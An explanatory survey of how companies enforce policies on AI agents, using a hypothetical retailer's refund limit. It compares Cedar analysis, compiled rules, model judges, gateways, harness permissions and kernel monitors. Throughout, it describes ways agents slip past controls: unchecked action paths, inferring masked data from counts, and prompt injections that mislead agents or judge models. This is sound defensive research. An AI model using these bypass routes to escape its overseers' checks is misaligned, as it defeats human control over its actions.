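Suppose Fernhill adds a marketing agent. The sales agent reads the customer table and sends it a summary, and the marketing agent emails the summary to an advertising firm. The sales agent never emailed anyone outside the company, and the marketing agent never opened the customer table. Two monitors that each watched one agent would allow everything. A central monitor can detect the leak, but only if it keeps a shared record:

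| What the monitor keeps | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | The marketing agent's email appears unrelated to the customer table |
| A verified identity for each event | One agent uses an approval meant for another |
| The order of events, and a way to tell whether the record is complete | The monitor approves the email before it has recorded the table lookup |
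| Labels on stored data | The sales agent saves the table in a shared folder, and another agent sends it the next day |

FORGE covers the first three with its event graph. It numbers each update, and the component that makes a decision waits until its copy of the graph has reached the number it needs. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a drug-safety system with five specialised agents. The policy required new approval from a supervisor for each agent session that used a government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised request got through, and the system still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. Average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

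A shared record is harder to keep when the agents run on different systems. According to AWS, AgentCore links the steps of a session with a token that passes from one component to the next. AgentCore's own gateways and runtimes forward the token automatically, but a company that routes calls through another vendor's gateway has to write code to forward it. Sessions also can't span AWS accounts or regions. FORGE would need access to the software that runs the agent, and Fernhill doesn't have that access for its sales agent. Tether handles only one agent so far.

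The record also has to be trustworthy. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers expect anyone who runs it independently to provide, among other things, authenticated events, reliable timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers. The record will contain sensitive data from the tool calls, so Fernhill would have to decide how long to keep it.

Simultaneous requests can break a limit shared by several agents, just as they can within one session. To prevent this, when refunds count toward the same daily total, the monitor has to decide them one at a time. Millstone and colleagues require this for any rule that depends on history. The monitor can still decide unrelated calls in parallel.

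### What analysis of Cedar policies can prove

AWS argues that policies outside the agent are practical at scale only if they are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Cedar policies are easier to reason about than those in stateful languages because a program can check them against every possible request before deployment.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains the comparison tool described earlier, which was released in June 2025. The tool translates both sets of policies into formulas, and a program called a solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. The two sets are equivalent if no such request exists, and any request the solver finds is a counterexample.

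*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable. This means that any equivalence or difference the analysis reports between two policy sets is real, and that in principle the analysis always reaches an answer. *Cedar* (2024) states the result as a theorem about policies that pass type checking and requests that fit the declared schema. The original proof was on paper, but AWS has since used Lean to check it.

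In one of AWS's examples, a photo-sharing app has a single policy that lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into two permits and a rule that forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version, though easier to read and seemingly equivalent, is less permissive, because owners can no longer view their own private photos.

Fernhill could use the same comparison to protect its refund limit. *AutoCedar* (2026) points out that many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. Finance could write a reference policy that allows everything except refunds above $500, and keep it only for checking, without deploying it. Before each change to the live rules took effect, the tool would check that the new rules allow nothing the reference policy forbids. If another team added a permit for every action, with no rule forbidding large refunds,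 the tool would return a counterexample, such as a refund of $501. Test cases would catch the mistake only if they included a refund above $500.

The type-checking condition matters in practice because Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a prohibition with such an error has no effect. If the refund amount were optional and a request omitted it, a rule forbidding amounts above $500 could cause an error, and a broad permit would then allow the refund.

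The analysis also covers only Cedar's own permit-or-forbid decisions. Two OBPE policies could allow exactly the same calls but return different fields, and Cedar's tools would find them equivalent. For rules about history, the available checks depend on the language:

| Language | What a rule can refer to | What someone can establish before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request | Whether two sets of policies allow the same requests |
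| Dogwood | Recent tool calls in the session | Nothing comparable for rules that use history |
| FORGE's Datalog | Any event that may have influenced the action | Some contradictions and redundant rules, though the checks can be incomplete when rules refer to themselves |
| Tether's language | Current labels and privileges | A chosen property for sequences of any length, if someone can find a proof |

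Fernhill could keep its refund limit in plain Cedar, where the analysis works, and use a language with memory only for rules that need it, such as the one on customer records.

### Inference and intent

Removing a field from a response guarantees only that the value is absent from that response. In the OBPE experiments, four final answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had inferred the address from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

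The proxy masked the email field in another agent's query results, but the agent could still filter by that field and count the matching rows. It found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The proxy allowed every query, and together the counts revealed part of the masked data. Researchers described the same problem in statistical databases in 1979.

To rule this out, a system would need noninterference, meaning that changing the hidden value would not affect anything the agent can observe. Neither OBPE nor Tether guarantees it. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, refusing to report on very small groups, or limiting how many related queries an agent can make, but they tested none of these. Banning every filter on a hidden field would be simpler, but it would break legitimate policies that use hidden fields to decide which rows to return.

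Refusals can reveal information too. OBPE returns only a generic failure, so that the agent can't learn the policy from error messages. FORGE explains its refusals, and ActPlane's agents complied far more often when they received a reason. Fernhill would have to choose between keeping its rules private and helping its agents follow them.

None of these proofs shows whether a company wrote the right rule. If Finance typed $5,000 instead of $500, OBPE would stop every agent from exceeding $5,000, and Cedar's tools could prove that two copies of the rule were identical. Comparing the live rules with a separate reference policy would catch the error only if whoever wrote the reference hadn't made the same mistake.

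## Experiments on turning written rules into enforceable policy

Fernhill wrote its customer-service handbook for people. The handbook requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500 and tells staff to be reasonable with loyal customers. An employee can follow both rules, but a policy engine needs conditions it can evaluate.

A company can enforce a written policy in two ways. It can have a language model translate the policy into exact rules once, then have ordinary software apply those rules to every call an agent makes. Or it can leave the policy in English and have a model judge each call against it.

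### How NOMOS compiles a policy

*NOMOS*, released in October, describes a compiler with four passes:

1. Software splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model rewrites each clause as "block these tools when this condition holds", choosing the condition from a fixed list. It does this five times because its output varies.
3. Software checks whether each proposed rule can work at all, repairs or rejects the ones that can't, and keeps those that most of the five attempts agree on.
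4. Software writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely and got some backwards, so they blocked what the policy allowed. The fixed list prevents this dangerous mistake, but a person has to prepare it and program each condition. The researchers needed 34 conditions for three kinds of business. At Fernhill, somebody would have to program "a manager has approved this refund" before the model could use it.

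The checks in the third pass catch rules that look sensible but would cause serious failures. A retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. NOMOS detected the deadlock using a table of which tools can satisfy each condition, and removed the two authentication tools from the rule. It also checks for conditions that read an argument the tool doesn't have, and for confirmation requirements on tools that only look things up.

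These defects were common. The model proposed 79 rules for the airline policy, 37% of which had a structural fault, and 53 for the retail policy, 13% of which did. Repairing rules and merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate trial with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Replaying old conversations in which no gate had been running exposed the error, because the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended well. Fernhill could test a new rule on last month's logs in the same way.

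At runtime, the NOMOS gate decides each call from a store of facts that come only from tool results and what the user wrote. The agent's own statements don't count, so an injected instruction can't release a payment by getting the agent to claim that someone approved it. The user of Fernhill's service agent is the customer, so its condition for a manager's approval would need to be stricter and accept only a result from the approval tool.

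The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Block unless approved" blocks a refund with no approval on record, but "block if rejected" allows it. NOMOS prefers the "unless" form for approvals.

### What the gate changed

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent given a company's written policy. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, using a small open-weight model as the agent. They counted how many of the agent's database changes broke a separate set of rules they wrote by hand, because grading the gate with its own rules would have been circular.

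| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

With the gate, the airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, while the retail agent made nearly as many as before. Neither agent's difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the gated airline agent was significantly more likely to complete the same task on every attempt when given two, three or four attempts.

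The violation rates without the gate depend on how strictly one reads the policy. In many violations, the agent made a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just proposed, the rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the improvement from adding the gate is still large.

The same ten airline rules worked unchanged with a different model, which may be the most useful result for a company with many agents. That model's violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, though the model made only 28 changes in 250 conversations. The compiled rules also did at least as well as 16 rules written by hand.

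The gate had a much larger downside on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark also used to test FORGE. AgentDojo has no company policies, so the researchers wrote their own, already knowing the attacks.

| Type of work | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
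| Office work | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

Most of the protection came from rules that let the agent act only on people, addresses and links that the user had named. In banking, where the rule also accepted anyone in the transaction history, it interfered little with ordinary work. In Slack, people often ask an agent to open a link that a colleague posted, and the rule can't distinguish that link from one an attacker posted. Repeating the user's request, the simple defence from the FORGE tests, let 31.9% of the banking attacks through but did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

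Even in banking, the gate didn't stop every payment that an attack caused. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent paid someone already in the transaction history. The rule permits such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as a success for the attacker.

### The refund rule through a compiler

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a mathematical proof to the process. A model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For Fernhill's refunds, the contract might be:

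```
before:  amount >= 0
run:     result = policy(amount, approved)
after:   if amount > 500 and not approved, then result == "deny"
```

The function must first pass automatically generated tests. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every possible input, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt.

But a model also writes the contract, so the proof can't show that the contract matches the handbook. VeriGuard prompts the rule's author to clarify ambiguities, and if nobody is available, it chooses the most plausible reading. At run time, a model also reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If it sets "approved" to true because a customer's email mentions an approval, the verified function will allow the refund.

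Two of the three benchmarks that Miculicich and colleagues used consist of access rules, such as which hospital role may query which patient database. These rules are much more like Fernhill's refund limit than its advice about loyal customers.

AgentCore includes a product feature that turns written rules into enforceable policy. According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, an administrator can type a rule such as "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500" and get a Cedar policy back. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says automated reasoning then checks the policy for faults.

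A newer version also produces Dogwood policies, so it can translate rules that depend on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the system splits a document into individual rules, sets aside any that Dogwood can't express, and translates the rest. Dogwood's compiler checks the output, and any error messages go back to the model, which can retry a limited number of times.

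One of AWS's examples is nearly Fernhill's rule. It requires a supervisor's approval, given within the last 30 minutes, for any refund over $500. With Fernhill's tool names, the translation would be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway-arn>"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m
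  AgentCore::Action::"Payments___request_approval"::response{
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

This is a good translation. A refund of exactly $500 needs no approval, an approval for one order can't be used to refund another, and the policy checks what the approval tool returned instead of what the agent asked for.

It also combines the gaps in AWS's private-bank and share-sale examples, because it neither compares amounts nor uses up the approval. Both gaps are in the English sentence, which has no requirement that the amounts match and no limit on how often an approval may be used. A manager reading the handbook would probably fill them in without noticing, but a faithful translator has no reason to. AWS returns each policy next to its source sentence and leaves a person to decide whether the policy matches its author's intent.

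### Having a model judge each call

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November, skip the translation. Google Cloud describes the procedure as follows:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and Google's Agent Gateway intercepts the response before the agent receives it.
2. The gateway sends a judge model the proposed call, the user's request, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and the company's rules in plain English.
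3. The judge checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules.
4. If the call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial message.

A rule in Google's documentation forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the judge rejects one of $89. Cedar could enforce that rule too. It is harder to write a fixed rule that checks whether a call matches what the user asked for. Suppose Dan asks an agent to summarise the week's bug reports, and one of them contains hidden instructions to refund an order for $300. The refund rule doesn't block the call because the amount is below Fernhill's limit, but the judge should refuse it because Dan never asked for a refund.

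The judge's weakness is that it bases its decisions on the conversation. In Google Cloud's example, a rule requires a manager's approval for marketing campaigns. A user writes that the manager has approved a $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign without anyone asking the manager. By the same reasoning, the judge might accept a customer's claim that Finance has approved a refund. The Dogwood rule wouldn't, because it checks for the approval tool's response.

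Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, quotes a Google engineer's advice to put any facts a policy depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's system instructions. A central rule then depends on every team keeping its own prompt up to date, the arrangement Fernhill wanted to get away from.

The judge is also a language model, so an attacker's text in the conversation could mislead it. For example, a malicious document could tell the judge that the compliance department has cleared the transfer. This attack is harder because it has to fool two models, one of which has only a narrow question to answer, but it is still possible. One of Google's sample rules applies "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority", apparently to rule out the usual excuses.

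Judges also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. In the NOMOS study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 160 of the agents' database changes and disagreed with the researchers' hand-written rules on 77. The model was wrong in 30 of those cases, according to the records. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. The hand-written rules were wrong in 3 cases, and 43 depended on interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers two changes. The researchers chose a sample with many violations, so these figures aren't a general error rate, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

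### Scores and thresholds

AgentCore's guardrail, the classifier that a Cedar policy can use, falls between a fixed rule and a judge. It checks the fields named in the policy for content such as violence or personal data and returns a score from 0 to 1. The policy sets the threshold for refusing a call.

Suppose an email that leaks a customer list scores 0.45 for personal data, and an ordinary reply that mentions a customer's delivery address scores 0.30. A threshold of 0.2 blocks both emails, 0.4 blocks only the leak, and 0.5 blocks neither. If another leak scores 0.25, no threshold can block both leaks and allow the ordinary reply.

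In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a rule against violent messages at the default threshold of 0.2. In one setup, the gateway blocked a Japanese threat three times out of four, probably because its score fluctuated around the threshold. In another, AgentCore couldn't compute a score because of how Jinno had written the policy, and it refused harmless requests too. Jinno recommends running such rules in LOG_ONLY first and comparing the mistakes at several thresholds.

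This classifier is harder to sway with arguments than Google's judge because it doesn't read the whole conversation, but that also means it can't determine whether a customer's address belongs in a particular email. It scores only the categories that Amazon provides, which don't include "unreasonable".

### Comparing rules with judges

NOMOS compares, on the airline tasks, its compiled rules with a judge modelled on PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the dialogue before every call that would change something. The agent completed 47.2% of tasks with the judge and 47.6% with the rules. It succeeded in all five attempts on 38% of tasks with the judge and 32% with the rules. Neither difference is significant, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the judge and 21.3 seconds with the rules. With a weaker model as the judge, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of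 tasks.

A good judge can therefore do about as well as compiled rules on a policy that suits compilation. The larger differences are in how the two behave:

| | Compiled rules | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same facts | Always the same answer | The answer may change |
| What an auditor can examine | The rule, its source sentence and the facts it used | A logged verdict and the judge's explanation |
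| Work per decision | About 3 microseconds in NOMOS | A model call for each decision |
| False refusals | A rule that is too broad refuses every matching call | The judge misreads some calls |
| A sentence nobody can make exact | Goes unenforced | The judge interprets it |

Rules that depend on past events can be slower to evaluate than the table suggests because, according to InfoQ, Dogwood's evaluation time can grow with the length of the event log. By comparison, a sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows the judge using 1,859 tokens to approve one refund.

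The judge's written explanation is easier to read than a Cedar policy, but an auditor who replays the call may get a different verdict. With a compiled rule, the auditor can replay the call and see exactly why it was refused.

Compiled rules also produce false refusals. The airline's policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but allows the passenger to upgrade the cabin. The same tool makes both changes, and the compiled rule blocked both. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. They found it by having a model review 43 of the gate's refusals, four of which were wrong for this reason.

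Compilers also miss parts of a policy. NOMOS produced candidate rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retailer's 12, and a sentence it misses goes unenforced without any warning at run time. AWS's tool returns a list of the rules it set aside, so people at least know to handle them another way.

### "Be reasonable with loyal customers"

The loyalty rule would be on that list. AWS's example of an untranslatable rule requires agents to exercise "sound professional judgment", which specifies no action, field or person to check. AWS recommends putting such requirements in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training. NOMOS would need a condition for "reasonable", which nobody knows how to program. VeriGuard might request a definition of "loyal" or assume one.

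A judge model can read a rule written as a sentence, but Google Cloud warns that models do better with hard numbers than with words like "reasonable". Suppose a customer of nine years wants to return a $180 jacket five weeks after the deadline. The judge might approve the return one day because of the nine years and refuse it the next because of the five weeks. Either decision is defensible, but two customers with the same case would get different answers.

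The rule is also a poor fit for any kind of gate, because it calls for generosity and a gate can only block actions. If the agent curtly refuses a refund, there is no refund call to check. A judge could block the refusal email if the agent sends it with a tool, but it couldn't issue the refund.

Fernhill could make part of the rule exact by, for example, giving customers with five orders in two years 60 days to return goods instead of 30. A compiler would handle that easily if the number of orders were available to the policy. But a customer with four orders and a good excuse would get only 30 days, even though the original sentence was probably meant to help people like her.

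Supporters of compiled rules can point out that the rules with the most money at stake are usually exact already. AWS argues that several layers of defence require treating a language model as an untrusted actor, and this would also apply to a model used as a judge. When a compiled rule is wrong, a person can find it in a file and correct it for every agent at once.

The best argument for judges is that people write handbooks for readers who understand what a request is for. The Slack results support this, since a rule that checked only whether the user had named a link stopped most of the agent's ordinary work, while a judge could tell which link "the article Bob posted" refers to. The researchers didn't test a judge on those tasks, so it is unknown how many attacks one would let through. But in their review of the airline and retail agents, the model flagged 14 changes based on handbook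 sentences that the hand-written rules had left out.

Fernhill can use both if the judge can block calls that Cedar and Dogwood permit but can't approve calls they forbid. Cedar and Dogwood would enforce the $500 limit, so an attacker who fooled the judge still couldn't get an $800 refund without a manager. The judge could still block a legitimate refund by mistake, so Fernhill should start it in observe mode, which Google calls dry run, and have a manager review the calls it would have blocked.

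## Measurements of which actions each design checks

Even a perfect refund rule has no effect on an action that never reaches an enforcement point. Claims about which designs an agent can bypass, such as Errico's ratings, have mostly been based on reasoning. In November, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) tested such claims by comparing what a control recorded with what the host machine's kernel observed.

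The guardscope tool first analyses a control's source code to predict which actions the control can check, then runs a fixed set of actions against a working deployment. Toyoda and colleagues test whether a control is on an action's path. Shaw assumes that it is and tests whether controls in different places make the same decisions.

### Fifteen action paths

An action path is a route by which a model's decision takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues examined how real harnesses carry out actions and found 15 action paths in nine families.

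| Family | Paths |
|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | A tool that changes only the program's own memory; tool code that uses files or the network directly |
| Started programs | A program the agent waits for; a program that keeps running after the tool call ends |
| Outgoing network traffic | A direct connection; a request through a helper program on the same machine |
| Remote tool servers | A tool call over HTTP |
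| Local tool servers | A tool call over standard input and output; a tool call over another local channel |
| Nested calls | A tool that itself calls a tool server |
| Delegation | Work handed to another agent |
| Deferred work | A job submitted to a scheduler or background service |
| Channels without a tool call | Effects the harness produces straight from the model's text; other protocol requests, such as reading a resource; requests from a tool server back to the harness |

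Some paths look alike but need different checks. The check on a tool call covers what a program does if the agent waits for it to finish, but no new check applies to anything the program does after the call returns. A scheduled job also runs later, but as part of another service, so a monitor that follows the agent's own processes can't easily connect the job to the agent.

The researchers compiled the list with two AI models, and each side proposed paths and reviewed the other's. Nobody has proved the list complete, and a fraction such as "5 of 15" depends partly on how finely they divided the list.

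The fraction also gives every path equal weight, however much the agent uses it. Fernhill's service agent might make nearly all its calls to remote tool servers over HTTP, so a gateway covering that one path could check almost everything the agent does. The same gateway would check much less of what the coding assistant does, because that agent works mostly through files and commands. Remote servers are common. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 49,562 records in the official MCP registry in October, of which 31,326 were current and had a suitable remote HTTP address.

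### What each placement should check

Toyoda and colleagues sort actions into three main outcomes. An action is "checked" if its channel crosses an enforcement point, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. A refund sent through Fernhill's gateway counts as checked whether or not the policy allows it. A direct connection from a laptop to the payment service is prevented if the company's firewall blocks it and bypassed if the firewall lets it through.

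The researchers worked out the expected outcome for every path under eight placements, including no control at all. The totals are:

| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
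| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel monitor | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When one agent delegates work to another, harness permissions apply to the second agent only if it shares the first agent's tool-calling system or inherits its settings.

Blocking direct network access closes one path that bypassed the checks, but it doesn't add any checks. Routing local tool servers through the gateway adds two checked paths. This can matter a lot because local servers were the norm until recently. In August 2025, 339 of 341 MCP clients supported tool servers that run as local programs, while only 95 supported the newer HTTP connection, according to *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025).

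Harness permissions cover five paths: tools that work in memory, programs the agent waits for, and three kinds of tool-server call. The harness dispatches all of these calls itself. The kernel monitor covers 13 paths because a program needs a system call for nearly every effect outside itself. The only path it can't check is a tool that changes only the program's own memory. This matters little for Fernhill because refunds and record leaks both have effects outside that memory. Whether the monitor can check a scheduled job depends on which events it monitors.

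Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products, mostly from documentation, and found that most use the placements with narrower coverage. Gateways are the largest group, and ActPlane is the only kernel-level control they count.

### Coverage and detail

A placement that checks more paths isn't necessarily more useful. For example, a gateway that checks one path can enforce the $500 limit, but a kernel monitor that checks 13 paths can't, because it can't read the amount.

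The kernel monitor checks the most paths but has the least information about what each action means. Its records also include events from unrelated programs on the same machine, which someone has to filter out.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for audit logs. It separately measures whether an action appears in the log and whether the entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. If Fernhill's log recorded a database call without the query, an auditor would know that the sales agent had used the database but not whether it had read one customer's record or all of them.

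A check at a lower layer sometimes has more reliable information. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a guard on tool calls with a sandbox, which restricts what a running tool can reach. When an agent opens a file, the guard receives the path the agent gave, while the sandbox acts on the file that path leads to. The sandbox's information is therefore more reliable for a rule that protects one particular file.

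### Why more checks above the kernel leave the same gaps

Five of the 15 paths bypass every placement except the kernel:

- direct use of files or the network by tool code
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs submitted to a scheduler or background service
- programs that keep running after the tool call ends
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

Gateways, harness permissions and in-process engines all fail to check these five paths, so using them together would still leave all five unchecked.

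Adding an HTTP gateway to harness permissions doesn't raise the total above five either, because the harness already checks HTTP tool calls. But it does give the company more information about those calls. For a refund, the harness can take the session into account, and the gateway can inspect the actual request on its way to the payment server.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five gaps but not in general. According to their table, combining harness permissions with a gateway and a block on direct network access would check five paths and prevent a sixth.

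Two of the five gaps are also less clear-cut than they appear in the table. The researchers' example of direct file use is Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files, but a hook can block one of those edits before it happens. Their classification fits better when a tool's code does something that isn't visible in its arguments.

The other is requests from a tool server back to the harness. In July, Model Context Protocol replaced these with "input_required" replies to ordinary tool calls, so a gateway in front of the server should be able to inspect both the question and the answer. But many servers haven't moved to the new release. Wang and colleagues probed 1,000 random registry entries and could determine the protocol version for 549 in November. Of those, 73% responded only to the older protocol, down from 80% of the 626 they could classify in October.

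### What the test runs found

Toyoda and colleagues took their measurements with a workload of 15 actions. These actions cover only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over standard input and output, direct operations by tool code, and direct network connections. Seven actions are tool calls, and the other eight include writing files, starting programs and connecting to the network.

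The software replays the same actions through a real harness in every run, without a language model, so differences between runs don't come from variation in a model's output. Before each run, it sends an action that the policy must refuse, and it begins the run only after the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would look like one that the agent had bypassed.

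A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, records what happens on the machine, and the researchers check the control's own log against this record. For example, if the log says an action was denied, the kernel record must contain no trace of that action.

They ran all eight placements with a harness called Pi. For the gateways, they used the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. They also tested agentgateway as an HTTP gateway. They repeated the HTTP gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got the same counts as with Pi.

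| Placement | Checked | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP gateway | HTTP tool calls | Local tool calls and the other eight actions |
| HTTP gateway, with direct network access blocked | HTTP tool calls | Local tool calls and six other actions |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | All seven tool calls | Six other actions |
| Harness permissions (with or without a gateway), or an in-process engine | All seven tool calls | The other eight actions |
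| Kernel monitor (ActPlane) | Seven of the other eight actions | All seven tool calls and one network message |

In the second and third rows, the network block prevented the two remaining actions, both direct connections.

ActPlane allowed six of the seven actions it checked and stopped the seventh, a program launch, by killing the process. Its results differ greatly from the kernel's derived total of 13 paths because that total counts what a monitor in the kernel could check, while an actual monitor receives only the events its hooks cover. Zheng and colleagues, who built ActPlane, promise only that it checks every event delivered to a configured hook, not every action. In these runs, the hooks didn't cover the tool calls, and ActPlane missed the network message because of a documented gap.

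ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

Harness permissions checked most of the actions that ActPlane missed, and vice versa. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, assuming neither interfered with the other. Toyoda and colleagues ran them separately, but recommend combining controls at different layers.

For the actions in the workload, the measurements agree with the derived outcomes after accounting for ActPlane's missing hooks. The outcomes for the other 11 paths, and every outcome that depends on the set-up, are still based on reasoning alone. The runs tested only two of the five paths credited to harness permissions and one of the five gaps that supposedly only the kernel can close.

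Nor does "checked" mean "decided correctly". Toyoda and colleagues didn't test whether the controls resist attacks or whether their policies make good decisions.

### Closing the other routes

A gateway needs both forced routing and restricted egress. Forced routing sends an agent's traffic to the gateway regardless of the agent's settings, and restricted egress blocks outgoing connections that would bypass the gateway.

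Khan (2026) argues in *Stop Means Stop* that these restrictions also make mistakes easier to notice. Khan built a gate that can hold an agent's action until a person decides on it, with wrappers around the agent's tools that send each action to the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, its actions normally bypass the gate unnoticed. But if the program can connect only to the gate, the unwrapped tool produces an error the first time it tries to reach anything else, and a developer can fix it.

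Khan tested five Python agent frameworks under this restriction. The gate worked with all of them, and the kernel blocked outside connections from an unwrapped tool. The test agents followed scripted plans, so they never needed to contact a language model. For a real agent, the restriction has to allow connections to the model and every other service the agent depends on.

Google's cloud platform combines forced routing with restricted egress. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, an administrator can send an existing agent's outgoing traffic through the gateway by changing the agent's deployment settings, without changing its code. The gateway then blocks traffic to unauthorised destinations.

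Allowing access by hostname takes some upkeep. Google Cloud lists nine services that agents need for standard operations such as logging. Hostnames must match exactly, without wildcards, and one of the nine has five possible hostnames. Deployment may fail if the administrator hasn't allowed access to a language model the agent needs.

Network restrictions don't cover shared files, shared memory or local communication between programs. The operating system has to restrict these, and in Khan's tests a filter on system calls blocked all three. Singh and Srinivasa also point out that approving a destination doesn't approve what an agent sends there, so something still has to check the content of the service agent's emails.

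The service agent is the easiest of Fernhill's agents to restrict, because it runs on a company server and needs to reach only a few destinations. Developers use so many websites that a list of allowed sites for the coding assistant would be long and often out of date. Fernhill would also still need hooks for the assistant's built-in tools.

Fernhill can also restrict access at the services the agents call. If the payment service accepts requests only from the gateway, direct connections fail from every machine, including any the network team missed. The customer database could do the same, which would force the sales agent's queries through the gateway even though Fernhill doesn't control the vendor's network.

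## Tests of whether one policy gives the same answer everywhere

Even if every action at Fernhill reached some check, the checks would be different pieces of software receiving different descriptions of the same action. An $800 refund might reach a gateway as a call to issue_refund with the amount 800, a hook as a line of shell text, and an egress proxy as a web request for 80000 cents. Each check has to translate what it receives into a request to the decision point, and Finance assumes the answer will always be the same.

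*One Policy, Four Interception Points*, which Shaw published in November, tests that assumption on one system. Shaw lists three ways it can fail. An interception point can mistranslate the action, for example by dropping an argument. It can mishandle the answer by forwarding a call that the policy denied. Or the decision logic can be wrong, in which case every interception point gives the same wrong answer and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

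### One set of cases, four routes

Shaw built Oathpost, the system under test, and also wrote its test suite, the extra test cases and the deliberate faults, so the study can miss problems that Shaw didn't think of. Anyone can recompute the results from the published data, but repeating the experiments requires Oathpost's source code, which Shaw hasn't released yet.

Oathpost's wrapper, MCP gateway, egress proxy and hook all consult one decision point. Its test suite contains 186 cases, each of which describes a proposed call and can also state the answer the policy should give. Shaw added 1,360 generated cases without expected answers, which test only whether these four routes give the same answer. They use inputs that programs often interpret differently, such as look-alike characters, unusual spellings of network addresses and deeply nested values. Six of the original cases can't go through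 the live decision point, which leaves 1,540 in total.

The wrapper's results were the baseline. For the other three, test code called an adapter fed each case to the real gateway, proxy or hook. A recorder captured the exchange with the decision point, and a dummy tool or server logged whether the call reached it. The tests did not use a real coding agent.

### What agreed and what nobody could compare

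In each of three runs, all 1,865 comparisons with the wrapper matched on the decision, the result of every rule and any changes to the arguments. The audit log held exactly one matching record per call.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the same decision point produced every answer. The comparisons test only whether the gateway, proxy and hook translate calls correctly. Fernhill would more likely have a gateway from AWS and a hook in Claude Code, perhaps with different policy engines behind them, and the study provides no evidence on how well those would agree.

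Many cases never got as far as a comparison, because an interception point had no way to carry the information in them:

| Interception point | Cases compared | Cases it couldn't carry | Due to the test adapter | Due to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 | 317 |
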